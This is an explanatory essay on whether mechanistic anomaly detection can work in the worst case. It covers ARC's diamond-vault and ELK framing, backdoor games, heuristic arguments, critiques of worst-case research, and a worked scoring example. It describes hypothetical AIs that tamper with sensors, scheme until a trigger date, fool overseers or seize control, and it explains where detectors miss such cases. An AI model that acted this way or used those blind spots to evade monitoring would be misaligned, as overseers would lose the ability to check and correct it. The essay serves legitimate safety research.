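# Whether mechanistic anomaly detection can work in the worst case

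## What is mechanistic anomaly detection, and what would count as success in the worst case?

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed method for catching an AI system whose results look good to the people checking them but aren't. A detector flags an input when the model's output on it comes from a different internal mechanism than the one behind its outputs on trusted data. The idea goes back to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works mostly on AI safety theory. MAD addresses a gap in ordinary testing. Testers can check a model's answer when they know the right one, but Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) observe in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that they have no principled way to tell whether the model reached it by its normal processing.

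The neighbouring field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what the parts of a neural network compute in terms a person can understand. MAD requires less, since a detector only has to flag when an unfamiliar mechanism is active. But it still needs a way to determine what counts as one mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that current tools are weak here because they identify which internal features are active on an input, whereas the mechanisms are in the network's parameters.

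### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard illustration, a vault that holds a diamond. The building has many sensors and actuators that can stop even a sophisticated robber, but coordinating them is too complicated for a person, so an AI system operates them. The system's main component is a predictor, a model that takes the current camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then executes the actions whose predicted footage the second model scores highest.

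Some action sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal, while others replace it with a fake or doctor the camera feed. Both kinds produce the same footage and get the same score. The second kind is sensor tampering, which makes the measurements look good without achieving what they are meant to measure. If tampering is easier than stopping a robber, a search for good footage will tend to find tampering.

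Extra sensors, such as a second camera trained on the first, a pressure plate under the diamond, or a guard who walks in and writes a report, make tampering harder, but each adds a measurement that a system could also falsify. A capable enough system could incapacitate the guard and write the report itself. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but object that nothing guarantees the precaution will hold against a more capable system.

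The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* adds two worries. Repeated hardening may produce a system that works well for a long time and then fails abruptly, when it has become very powerful. A "sensor reading" may also be just an entry in a dataset in some data centre, which a successful takeover could rewrite however many cameras fed into it. The post also includes counterarguments. It is hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace, other AI systems could help find the sensors' weak points, and the people reviewing the recordings could reject any plan that looked even slightly suspicious. ARC has not shown that sensors must fail, but it has reasons not to rely on them alone.

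### Eliciting what the predictor already represents

The predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, so its internal computation must somehow reflect the doctoring, but extracting that information is difficult. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the information it has about the world when humans cannot check the report.

One could train an extra output, a "reporter", to answer questions about the diamond in simple situations where people know the truth, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree in simple situations, because the person is right. When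 a plan fools the person, only the direct translator reports the theft, but nothing in the training data favours it over the human simulator.

MAD tries to avoid this problem without training a reporter. ARC proposes collecting cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe, finding the reason inside the model why the predicted footage shows a diamond, and checking whether that reason still applies in each new case. Suppose the predictor works like a physics simulation. The footage normally stays constant because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage still doesn't change, but now because the robber noted the diamond's appearance and built something to match. The original explanation would fail even if the replica were correct to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small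 disturbances don't dislodge them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

All this depends on what "reason" means. ARC hopes to make that precise through heuristic arguments, which are formal but unproven lines of reasoning that estimate a quantity.

### The detection task

ARC states the task in terms of a function $f: X \to \mathbb{R}$, which combines the AI model with some property of its output. In the vault, $x$ is a situation together with a plan, and $f(x)$ measures how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. A trusted dataset $D$ contains cases in which people believe that good-looking results really are good. On $D$, $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Given a new input $x^*$, the task is to determine how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that explain the variation of $f$ on $D$,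 and how much comes from something new. If $f(x^*)$ is high and the old reasons don't account for it, the detector should flag $x^*$.

In Keenan and colleagues' more practical version, a defender receives the trained weights and a small trusted set, knows nothing about how the model was trained, and must decide for each test input whether the output comes from mechanisms present in the trusted set. Both versions assume the trusted data is clean. If tampering is common in $D$, it is one of the normal mechanisms and the detector will not flag it.

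Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas MAD looks for unusual processing of an input by the model. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC illustrated the ordinary kind with a factory that measures its widgets and discards any that lie several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Each method can flag inputs that the other does not. A network that has learned to add may receive larger numbers than any in its training and add them with the same algorithm, so the input is unusual but the mechanism is normal. Conversely, an image that looks ordinary may contain a perturbation too faint to see that triggers a quite different computation.

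### Misses and false alarms

A miss is when the detector passes a result that tampering has made look good, and a false alarm is when it flags a result that is actually good. Both errors are possible even if the detector tells mechanisms apart perfectly, because it responds to novelty rather than harm.

Filan asked Xu whether a detector would miss a model that forms the same plan on every day of training, which is to behave until day 50 and then take over. On day 50 the model carries out the plan it has always had, so its behaviour might not count as anomalous. Xu answered that any explanation of the model's good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 it comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector should flag the input. He conceded that this rule would also raise false alarms, for example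 on New Year's Day 2024 if the model had seen only earlier dates in training.

How bad the false alarms get depends on where new inputs come from. Xu argued that if they come from the same distribution as $D$, the detector can safely flag everything it has never seen. Something absent from a million trusted samples can't happen much more often than once in a million, so the false alarm rate should be about that low too. This argument is convincing for any single mechanism, but weaker where good behaviour rests on a great many rare mechanisms, because the chance that the next case brings one of them for the first time can be much higher. In ARC's example, the detector must allow for one case of tampering in a billion trusted ones, and the diamond's apparent safety normally rests on a billion equally common kinds of regularity. The detector then can't tell a new case that rests on just one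 of them from tampering. ARC regards this kind of error as mild and manageable.

It treats inputs unlike anything in $D$ as a more serious problem. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a thief, or because someone has tampered with the sensors. If the trusted data contain no robberies, a detector with a strict notion of "same mechanism" will flag both the clever defence and the tampering, even though the owner wanted the AI for the clever defence. A looser notion would let the defence through, but Filan objected that a description loose enough to cover a sensible response to a new situation might also cover "wait until a takeover is possible, then take over".

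ARC has sketched a possible solution that uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. If no robber came, or a defence stopped one, both sensors look normal because the diamond is safe. If a robber tampered with the sensors, the normal readings have no such shared cause, because the robber falsified each of them. A detector might therefore accept new causes of normal readings as long as they affect the sensors by keeping the diamond safe. ARC set this idea aside until it had a firmer notion of explanation.

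### Planner, attacker, schemer

Arguments about whether MAD can work often conflate three opponents. Each opponent controls different things, and "worst case" and "efficient" mean something different for each.

The planner is the search procedure in the vault. It chooses $x^*$ but does not help build the predictor. Trying many plans and keeping the one with the highest score is enough to select for tampering, even if nothing in the system aims at deception. The search need not be a separate program, since a trained network might do something similar internally. The worst-case standard requires a method to work for every predictor that training could plausibly produce, however it represents the world, and for every plan the search might return. A single possible predictor on which the method fails refutes it, even if that predictor is contrived. ARC holds to this standard because it fears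 that methods that work on today's systems will break without warning on more capable ones. "Efficient" here means competitive. Christiano and colleagues ask that training with the safeguard take about as much computation as training without it, and that the resulting model run in about the same time. False alarms do the most harm in this setting because the planner's purpose is to find plans nobody has seen before.

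The outside attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden change to a model that alters its behaviour on one special input, the trigger. One can look for a backdoor by inspecting the model at rest, or wait for a suspicious input and ask whether that input is a trigger. MAD does the latter, which ARC expects to be radically easier. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a paper from ARC, turns it into a game:

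1. The attacker picks an original function $f$ from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks a second function $f^*$ from the class, which differs from $f$ on the trigger and on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

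A class is defendable if the defender can win with high enough probability. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why the trigger must be random. An attacker free to choose it could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and use a point where they disagree. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original, and could do no better than guess. So "worst case" in this game covers every original function, every distribution and every backdoored function, but only an average over triggers. "Efficient" means that the defender runs in polynomial time, which is time bounded by some fixed power of the size of the problem. This is a much looser limit than ARC's practical one. A polynomial-time defence could still take far more compute than training the model did, but a proof that no such defence exists would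 also rule out defences that take little compute.

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training so that it can behave badly later. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) treats "scheming" as another name for deceptive alignment, and points out that current training methods improve average behaviour without giving good guarantees about the worst case. ARC's example is a network trained to predict videos that wants as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately during training because it needs to survive, but after deployment it gives false answers that help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network may be active both times. ARC hopes the mechanism still differs, because the outputs vary with what the model believes about the video in training, and with what is strategically useful to say after deployment.

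ARC treats scheming as a special kind of backdoor, in which the training process is the attacker and any clue that training is over is the trigger. The backdoor game was winnable because it assumed a randomly chosen trigger, but a schemer's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation. However, a developer can record everything that happens in training, whereas an outside attacker works in secret. Experimenters mostly use planted backdoors because, as Keenan and colleagues say, nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. A detector that does well on these tests has beaten particular attackers, and it is debatable how much we can infer about schemers from that.

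Against a schemer, the worst case includes every model that training could plausibly produce, including models that know about the detector and design their tampering to look normal to it. False alarms matter less here, since it may be acceptable to flag anything unfamiliar and have people look at it. "Efficient" again means using an amount of compute comparable to that of training and running the model, which rules out testing until something goes wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* notes that random testing is slow when catastrophes are rare, because a tester would need on the order of a billion runs to see a failure that occurs on one input in a billion. Even then, a model smarter than the program judging its outputs might get the catastrophic output past that program.

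Only one of the three contests, the attacker's, has an exact mathematical statement. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that a working MAD would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. It also says that nobody has managed to turn MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC considers MAD an optional part of its plans and has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

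## Why does ARC demand a method that holds in the worst case, and who disagrees?

ARC applies its worst-case standard to ideas before anyone writes code. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, described the procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternates between thinking of an algorithm that might keep an AI aligned and a plausible story about how that algorithm fails. An algorithm fails if it produces an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it, or if it isn't competitive. He rejects a proposal if he finds one coherent story of either kind of failure, even an unlikely one.

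For ELK, Christiano and colleagues describe this as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker":

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail, including how the model works inside.
3. The builder says which reporter they hope training will produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
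5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible, for example by asking for more detail until a contradiction appears.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. ARC would be glad to end up with either a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes the problem look impossible.

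### A round of the game

The first proposal for the vault, training a reporter on easy questions, failed because the human simulator does as well in training as the direct translator. The breaker makes this concrete by assuming that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has one for where the diamond is. The direct translator works out the human's variables from the predictor's. The human simulator uses the human's net to compute what a person would conclude from only the actions and the video.

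The builder's next idea is to change who labels the training data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and then reports what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives the wrong answer while the direct translator gives the right one, so for the first time training favours the direct translator.

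The breaker then imagines a reporter that reasons as well as it can with human concepts. It checks for all hundred vulnerabilities, so it catches number 9. On the training data, it errs only where the predictor has missed the tampering, and the direct translator errs there too. But a superhuman AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The direct translator would report this tampering, but the other reporter would miss it because no human concept corresponds to it.

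The builder could try to expand human understanding with AI assistants that do science and explain their results. The breaker answers that assistants able to teach people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than the predictor did, which would make the strategy uncompetitive. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

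People outside ARC have also proposed methods. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one such proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer about a real diamond and a convincing fake. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick a world consistent with the footage, which makes its answers vary a great deal without making them more honest.

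### What counts as a counterexample

For ELK, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. Borderline cases of tampering don't count. A model meets all three conditions if it correctly predicts the footage because it plans to swap the diamond for a fake, and then says the diamond is still in the room.

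The story must also be plausible, but Christiano sets a low bar for that. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked him how he decides that a story is a good enough reason to abandon an algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible.

Sometimes somebody finds that a story is inconsistent, as Christiano did with one of his own. It was about a scheme that searches for a model of the world which people can understand and which also predicts camera footage. In the story, the best predictor simulates the world atom by atom and reads the footage off the simulated computer that stores it. Statements about diamonds and robbers would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out. But the computer is itself part of the world, and it can't run a detailed simulation of physics that includes itself.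 A milder version, in which the AI's concepts are only lower-level or stranger than ours, leads to the same difficulty, and he thinks that one could really happen.

Shah objected that one can reject any proposal by saying that its designers don't fully control what the algorithm learns, so something unsafe might happen in a situation they never considered. Christiano replied that he wants a more specific story about what kind of model training produced and why it turns dangerous, but he admitted that he has to stop adding detail somewhere and that the procedure isn't mechanical. So a counterexample in this game is weaker than one in mathematics, because it is an informal argument that something could happen, and careful people can disagree about whether it succeeds.

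### Failures without feedback

Engineers usually improve a technology by watching it fail. ARC demands a method that holds in the worst case mainly because some AI failures wouldn't allow this. A scheming AI would pass every test until it was too late to use the results. Other failures would never be detected. In the interview with Filan, Mark Xu imagined an AI that takes over every camera and heartbeat monitor, so that a lone survivor with access to every sensor ever built couldn't tell that everyone else was dead.

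Christiano and colleagues at ARC also fear that a method that works for AI at roughly human level could stop working soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. Methods that rely on people being able to outsmart the AI are the most obvious examples. The warning signs may be unclear until the danger is very close, and rapid progress in AI would leave even less time to react.

These are good reasons to distrust a detector's track record. A detector that has caught every known case of tampering may have missed cases nobody knows about. But these reasons don't show that a worst-case method exists, or that a detector which fails on some conceivable model would fail on the models people build.

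Christiano also gives a more practical reason, that worst-case research can be quicker. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail takes less work than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use simple or extreme toy cases, since a worst-case method has to handle those too, and they don't need to forecast what future AI will look like. He compares this to the beginnings of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. He grants that most theorists get past this stage quickly and that a story about the world can never be fully precise.

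### Several reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often mix up different reasons for assuming the worst case. One reason is that something is optimising against you. If ten clever people check a hostile AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, the AI will look for a trap that all ten miss, so the check may fail even if most possible actions are harmless.

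People often confuse this with a situation in which most of the options happen to be bad. Some researchers argue that training has more ways to arrive at a deceptive model than at an aligned one. Even if that is true, Shlegeris says, training isn't a search for a deceptive model. If half the models that training might find were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting one.

Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know that usually nobody is listening, because a solution that works in that worst case also works in every easier one. Shlegeris adds that a hundred failures can be worth guarding against together even if each is unlikely, and that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

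He also considers where effort makes the most difference, supposing that the chance of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped curve as alignment progresses. A little extra progress then helps most when that chance is near one half, so someone who thinks disaster unlikely should work on scenarios worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it likely should work on better ones. This supports preparing for moderately bad scenarios, whereas ARC asks for a method that holds in the worst case.

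A schemer that knows about the MAD detector is optimising against it, and so is a planner if passing the detector raises a plan's score. Neither fact explains why the detector should work for every model that training could produce. That demand depends mostly on the cryptographer's reason, unless training itself works against the people checking the model. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests that it might, because training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, "and quite possibly to fool us", whereas nobody has optimised the outside world in this way. The post concludes that researchers can safely learn about the world from samples but have to take the model itself apart. Shlegeris's point still applies, because selection for looking good isn't the same as selection for beating a particular detector. How much the difference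 matters depends on how often models look good without being good, and neither post establishes how often that happens.

### The case for typical models

A detector that holds in the worst case would be better than one that usually works, but many critics doubt that anyone can build one. A machine-learning researcher who commented on Shlegeris's post, and whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, expects most such assumptions to make the problem impossible. The researcher also thinks that many assumptions based on experiments will hold until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.

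Part of this is simple mathematics. Let $f(\theta, x)$ measure how well a method $\theta$ does in case $x$. The worst result can't be better than the average one:

$$\min_x f(\theta, x) \le \mathbb{E}_x[f(\theta, x)]$$

Any method that is good enough in its worst case is also good enough on average, but many methods that meet the average standard fail in some case. Requiring worst-case performance can therefore only shrink the set of acceptable methods, and it may leave none.

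Another commenter replied that this depends on the goal. No learning algorithm can predict well in every conceivable world, but it is sensible to ask for low regret in every world, which roughly means not doing much worse than the best strategy one could have picked with hindsight. The commenter hoped that "don't let your robot deliberately murder you" is also a reasonable worst-case goal, though nobody knows whether it is feasible. ELK's goal is similarly limited, since a model would only have to report what it already represents. That makes the goal less absurd than perfect prediction, but it isn't evidence that anyone can achieve it.

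Critics often complain that the counterexamples are unrealistic, because real networks don't do tidy inference on Bayes nets or simulate atoms. Christiano agrees, but expects powerful models to take many steps that resemble logical deduction, updating on evidence or modelling physics. He knows of no alignment method that works because a model is messy, so he doubts that a method which fails on tidy reasoning would succeed on the messy kind. This is a reasonable argument against methods that are supposed to work for any model. It is less convincing against someone who builds a detector around regularities that real networks happen to share, since that detector might still be useful even if it fails on a Bayes net that nobody will ever train.

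Erik Jenner's research on MAD takes roughly that route. He isn't affiliated with ARC, and his approach doesn't depend on heuristic arguments. He starts from methods that researchers can run on existing networks, including crude detectors of unusual internal activations, and compares them on benchmarks. He thinks that detecting outputs produced for unusual reasons would be a helpful safety tool even without a guarantee that scales indefinitely. Work of this kind can also give disappointing results quickly, which theory often can't. For instance, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that its detectors separate normal from anomalous cases well on only some tasks.

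Whether that is enough depends on how closely future models will resemble the ones in the experiments, and on whether anyone would notice when the resemblance ended. If detectors get gradually worse as models improve, developers can see it and respond. But a detector might work until a model becomes capable of hiding from it, and then the earlier good results would have been misleading. The experiments can't rule this out, and ARC's stories don't show that it is likely.

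The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that situations like those in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC goes further and allows that a pathological pair of mechanisms that no efficient detector can separate may interest only theorists. Even theorists would still face the open questions of how to measure failures and how to design detectors that fail gracefully. ARC also thinks the difficulty might remain manageable for a long time, possibly until AI systems are well beyond human ability. It wants to find such a pair anyway because it is looking for a solution that scales indefinitely. If such a pair exists, researchers can't rely only on the fact that tampering uses a different mechanism, and would need to find something else about tampering to exploit.

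Christiano doesn't think theory can replace experiments either. He thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and that only empirical work matters. Even if theory produced a really good algorithm, he expects the applied work to take orders of magnitude more effort. He wants both kinds of research to happen at the same time, so much of his disagreement with the empirical side is about what theorists should do.

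### How likely is ARC's plan to work?

People close to ARC have given very different odds, partly because they were answering different questions. In 2021 Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. He attributed the number to "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns about the method. He later guessed about 20% for a narrower claim, that efficient detectors can always tell sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart in a way that rules out sensor tampering.

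The most pessimistic estimate comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and published *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* after he left. He gives about a 0% chance of working to ARC's plan to automatically produce explanations of a model's behaviour in a formal language and use them for MAD or for estimating the probability of rare catastrophes. He reports that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%, and says that at those odds the work would clearly be worth doing. His figure is best read as a strong personal judgment, because it reflects how the arguments look to him and makes no allowance for his being wrong. He knows it sounds overconfident, but reasons that with so much at stake, even a small allowance would oblige him to work at ARC.

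His reasons are mostly technical. They concern the explanations and, in his second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the plan for using them. He doesn't claim that a worst-case standard is a mistake in principle. He also thinks the research has a decent chance of producing a useful practical technique, and that ARC deserves credit for having an ambitious plan at all. The effort is small by the AI industry's standards. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts the number of full-time researchers on the agenda at between one and ten.

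One ARC researcher replied that the best argument for the research was an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought this would quite likely be useful for something even if the full plan changed. The researcher basically agreed that some of what Matolcsi described was incredibly daunting. After further discussion, the researcher also conceded that realistic uses couldn't avoid one of Matolcsi's main problems, how to treat facts that a model has simply picked up from its data.

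In 2026 another researcher, who had returned to ARC, replied in more detail that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions. The researcher said these answers were bolder and easier to prove wrong, so the plan should succeed or fail sooner. The researcher added that ARC aims to show how to align systems "in the current paradigm", without promising anything about all future ones, and that if an AI builds another AI, nothing guarantees that the new one will be aligned. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage, so his 0% estimate applies to the plan as it stood in early 2025.

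ARC still wants a method that works in the worst case, but it now approaches the problem differently. *A Mike's-Eye View* aims for an estimate of catastrophic behaviour that holds up against an adversary, but starts from estimators that work on average over randomly chosen networks. A trained network is far from random, but it might be a typical member of a more specific family. Describing that family to the estimator would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. The post calls many of its ideas about this half-baked and admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. It says that good toy examples would be a big win and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

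## How could an explanation of a model's behaviour expose an anomaly?

A detector can use an explanation only if a program can check whether it covers a particular case, and many true explanations can't be checked this way. In the vault example, one could explain that the model predicts the diamond will stay put because its developers trained it to match reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. But the developers also trained it to predict what a doctored camera shows, so this explanation doesn't help separate honest footage from doctored footage.

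The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this a teleological explanation and wants a mechanistic one instead, which would show how the model's weights and the distribution of inputs lead to the footage. It would have to explain why millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, why several cameras show the diamond from consistent angles, and why it stays the same from frame to frame. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that a large network produces such a pattern, so it is looking for a weaker kind of reasoning, called a heuristic argument.

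### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, take their first example from number theory. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number below $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$. It is extremely hard to calculate how often $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime, but if the two events are unrelated, we can multiply their probabilities and expect about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs below $N$. The general rule is to guess

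$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

when we know nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ are related. This is the presumption of independence, which the mathematician Terence Tao had already described in much the same form.

The guess can change. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until we account for the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%, but without a proof nobody can rule out a further consideration that changes it completely.

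The rule also works for physical systems. Suppose 15 balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving in a random direction. Describing the whole table takes 60 numbers. If we treat the balls as independent, we only need to track the distribution of one ball's position and velocity, which are four numbers. This gives a probability of about 50% that most of the balls are on the left half after 20 seconds. But the estimate overlooks the possibility that every ball starts out moving almost parallel to the dividing line, with none in another's path, so that they all stay on the left. This is very unlikely, but after a long time it accounts for most of the remaining bias to the left.

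Someone could also estimate these quantities by running the system many times. Christiano and colleagues concede that seeing a program output 1 on a thousand random inputs is better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than any heuristic argument would be. But sampling is slow when the event is rare, and it doesn't reveal why the program outputs 1. A tester would get the same results if someone had obfuscated the program's code. A heuristic argument has to refer to quantities inside the computation, which a detector can then check on a new input. Christiano and colleagues think this difference is important but admit that they can't define it formally.

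They want a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it returns an answer even without any arguments, and revises that answer with each argument it is given. They list six properties a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and its estimates should never contradict a proof it has been given. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

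### Passing means and covariances through a computation

Cumulant propagation is their most concrete example of a heuristic argument. It passes statistics through a computation one step at a time. Take the small computation

$$C = (z_1 + z_2)(1 + z_2),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average value of $C$.

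The crudest method tracks only means. The mean of $z_1 + z_2$ is 0 and the mean of $1 + z_2$ is 1. Presuming that the two factors are independent, we multiply their means and estimate that their product has mean 0.

A better method also tracks covariances, where $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\mathbb{E}[Y]$ measures how far two quantities vary together. Both factors contain $z_2$, and the method carries this fact forward in three steps:

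1. The covariance of $z_2$ with itself is its variance, 1.
2. Adding a constant changes nothing, so $\mathrm{Cov}(1+z_2,\, z_2) = 1$.
3. Since $z_1$ is unrelated to $z_2$, $\mathrm{Cov}(1+z_2,\, z_1+z_2) = 1$.

The estimate for the product is now $0 \times 1 + 1 = 1$, which is exactly right.

In a computation with $n$ steps, tracking every covariance takes time proportional to about $n^2$. A faster version tracks only the pairs on a list and sets all other covariances to zero. This list is the argument. For $C$ it needs only the three pairs above, and if we delete any of them, the estimate drops to 0. So the list explains why the average is 1 instead of 0, and a program can split the explanation into pieces and measure how much each contributes. The full method does the same with cumulants, which extend means and covariances to larger groups of quantities. Each cumulant measures the part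 of a group's joint behaviour that the smaller groups within it don't account for, and the method assumes by default that untracked cumulants are zero.

This default can give impossible answers. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of $X$ with $Y$ is 0.9, and so is that of $Y$ with $Z$. Nobody has tracked the covariance of $X$ with $Z$, so the method sets it to 0. It then estimates that

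$$\mathbb{E}[(X - 2Y + Z)^2] = 6 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 0 = -1.2,$$

although a square can't be negative. If $X$ and $Z$ both closely follow $Y$, they must also be related to each other. One could simply replace negative estimates with zero, but Christiano and colleagues reject this because it throws away the information behind the estimate and breaks the rule about sums. In 2022 ARC's priority in formalising the presumption of independence was to find a better estimator.

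ARC doesn't insist on this kind of explanation. It has said that causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, might serve the same purpose, and it expects both to face similar difficulties.

### Two sensors and a glider

In December 2022, Christiano published a toy example of how an explanation could separate two causes of the same observation. It uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell is either alive or dead and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

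Imagine scientists who don't know these rules and have sensors on only two cells, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. On 0.01% of steps, A fires and B fires exactly 100 steps later, which is a hundred times the rate of about 0.0001% expected if the two were unrelated. The scientists train a model to reproduce the sensor readings. Suppose the model works by filling a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and running the rules.

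The scientists then look for a heuristic argument about the model that accounts for the correlation. If they treat all cells as independent, they predict no correlation. A better argument includes the chance that a glider forms in the starting grid, passes A, and reaches B without hitting anything. This raises the estimate to about 0.004%, forty times the estimate that assumes independence but still less than half the true rate.

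The argument is crude, but it is specific enough to test on a single case. When A and B fire 100 steps apart, a program can check in the model's simulation whether the five cells of a glider were there and the path was clear. If so, the usual explanation covers the case. Otherwise the timing was a coincidence or had some other cause. The scientists don't have to know what a glider is, or even read the argument.

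A glider gun is a larger pattern that emits a stream of gliders. If one forms and its gliders pass A and B, the scientists would want the detector to report gliders. But the detector would flag them as anomalies, because the argument included only the usual way gliders form, which is by chance in the starting grid. This is the same kind of false alarm as the one about a clever defence in the vault.

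### Scoring a new case

A realistic explanation covers many causes, and some of them may be bad. Even if people have kept all tampering out of the trusted dataset $D$, tampering might still have some small probability on inputs of that kind, so the best explanation would include it, without a label. The algorithm that the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022 doesn't need to know which causes are bad. It only needs an upper limit on how common they are:

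1. Find an explanation $\pi$ of why the diamond so often appears safe on $D$.
2. Choose a number $\varepsilon$ larger than the probability of tampering and all other bad causes on $D$.
3. Consider every sub-explanation $\pi'$, which keeps some of the mechanisms in $\pi$ and leaves out the rest. Call it "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the effect.
4. For a new input $x^*$ on which the diamond appears safe, work out how much of that appearance each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for, and take the smallest amount as the score.
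5. Flag $x^*$ if the score is low.

Step 4 is cautious because any plausibly good sub-explanation might be the complete set of good causes. If even one such sub-explanation fails to cover $x^*$, the diamond might appear safe for a bad reason.

Suppose the diamond can appear safe through five causes, exactly one of which operates in each case, and let $\varepsilon = 0.002$. A plausibly good sub-explanation can then omit causes only if their probabilities add up to at most 0.002.

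| Cause | Probability on $D$ | Can a plausibly good sub-explanation omit it? | Score of a case that rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes near the vault | 0.5000 | No | 1 |
| The door keeps a robber out | 0.3000 | No | 1 |
| The alarm scares a robber away | 0.1975 | No | 1 |
| The robber drops the diamond and it rolls back | 0.0015 | Yes | 0 |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.0010 | Yes | 0 |

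Only three sub-explanations are plausibly good. One keeps all five causes, one leaves out only the tampering, and one leaves out only the dropped diamond. Leaving out both would lose 0.0025, which is too much. The detector correctly flags the tampering, but it also flags the dropped diamond, which is harmless. On new inputs that resemble $D$, it would flag one case in 400, and three in five of its alarms would be false.

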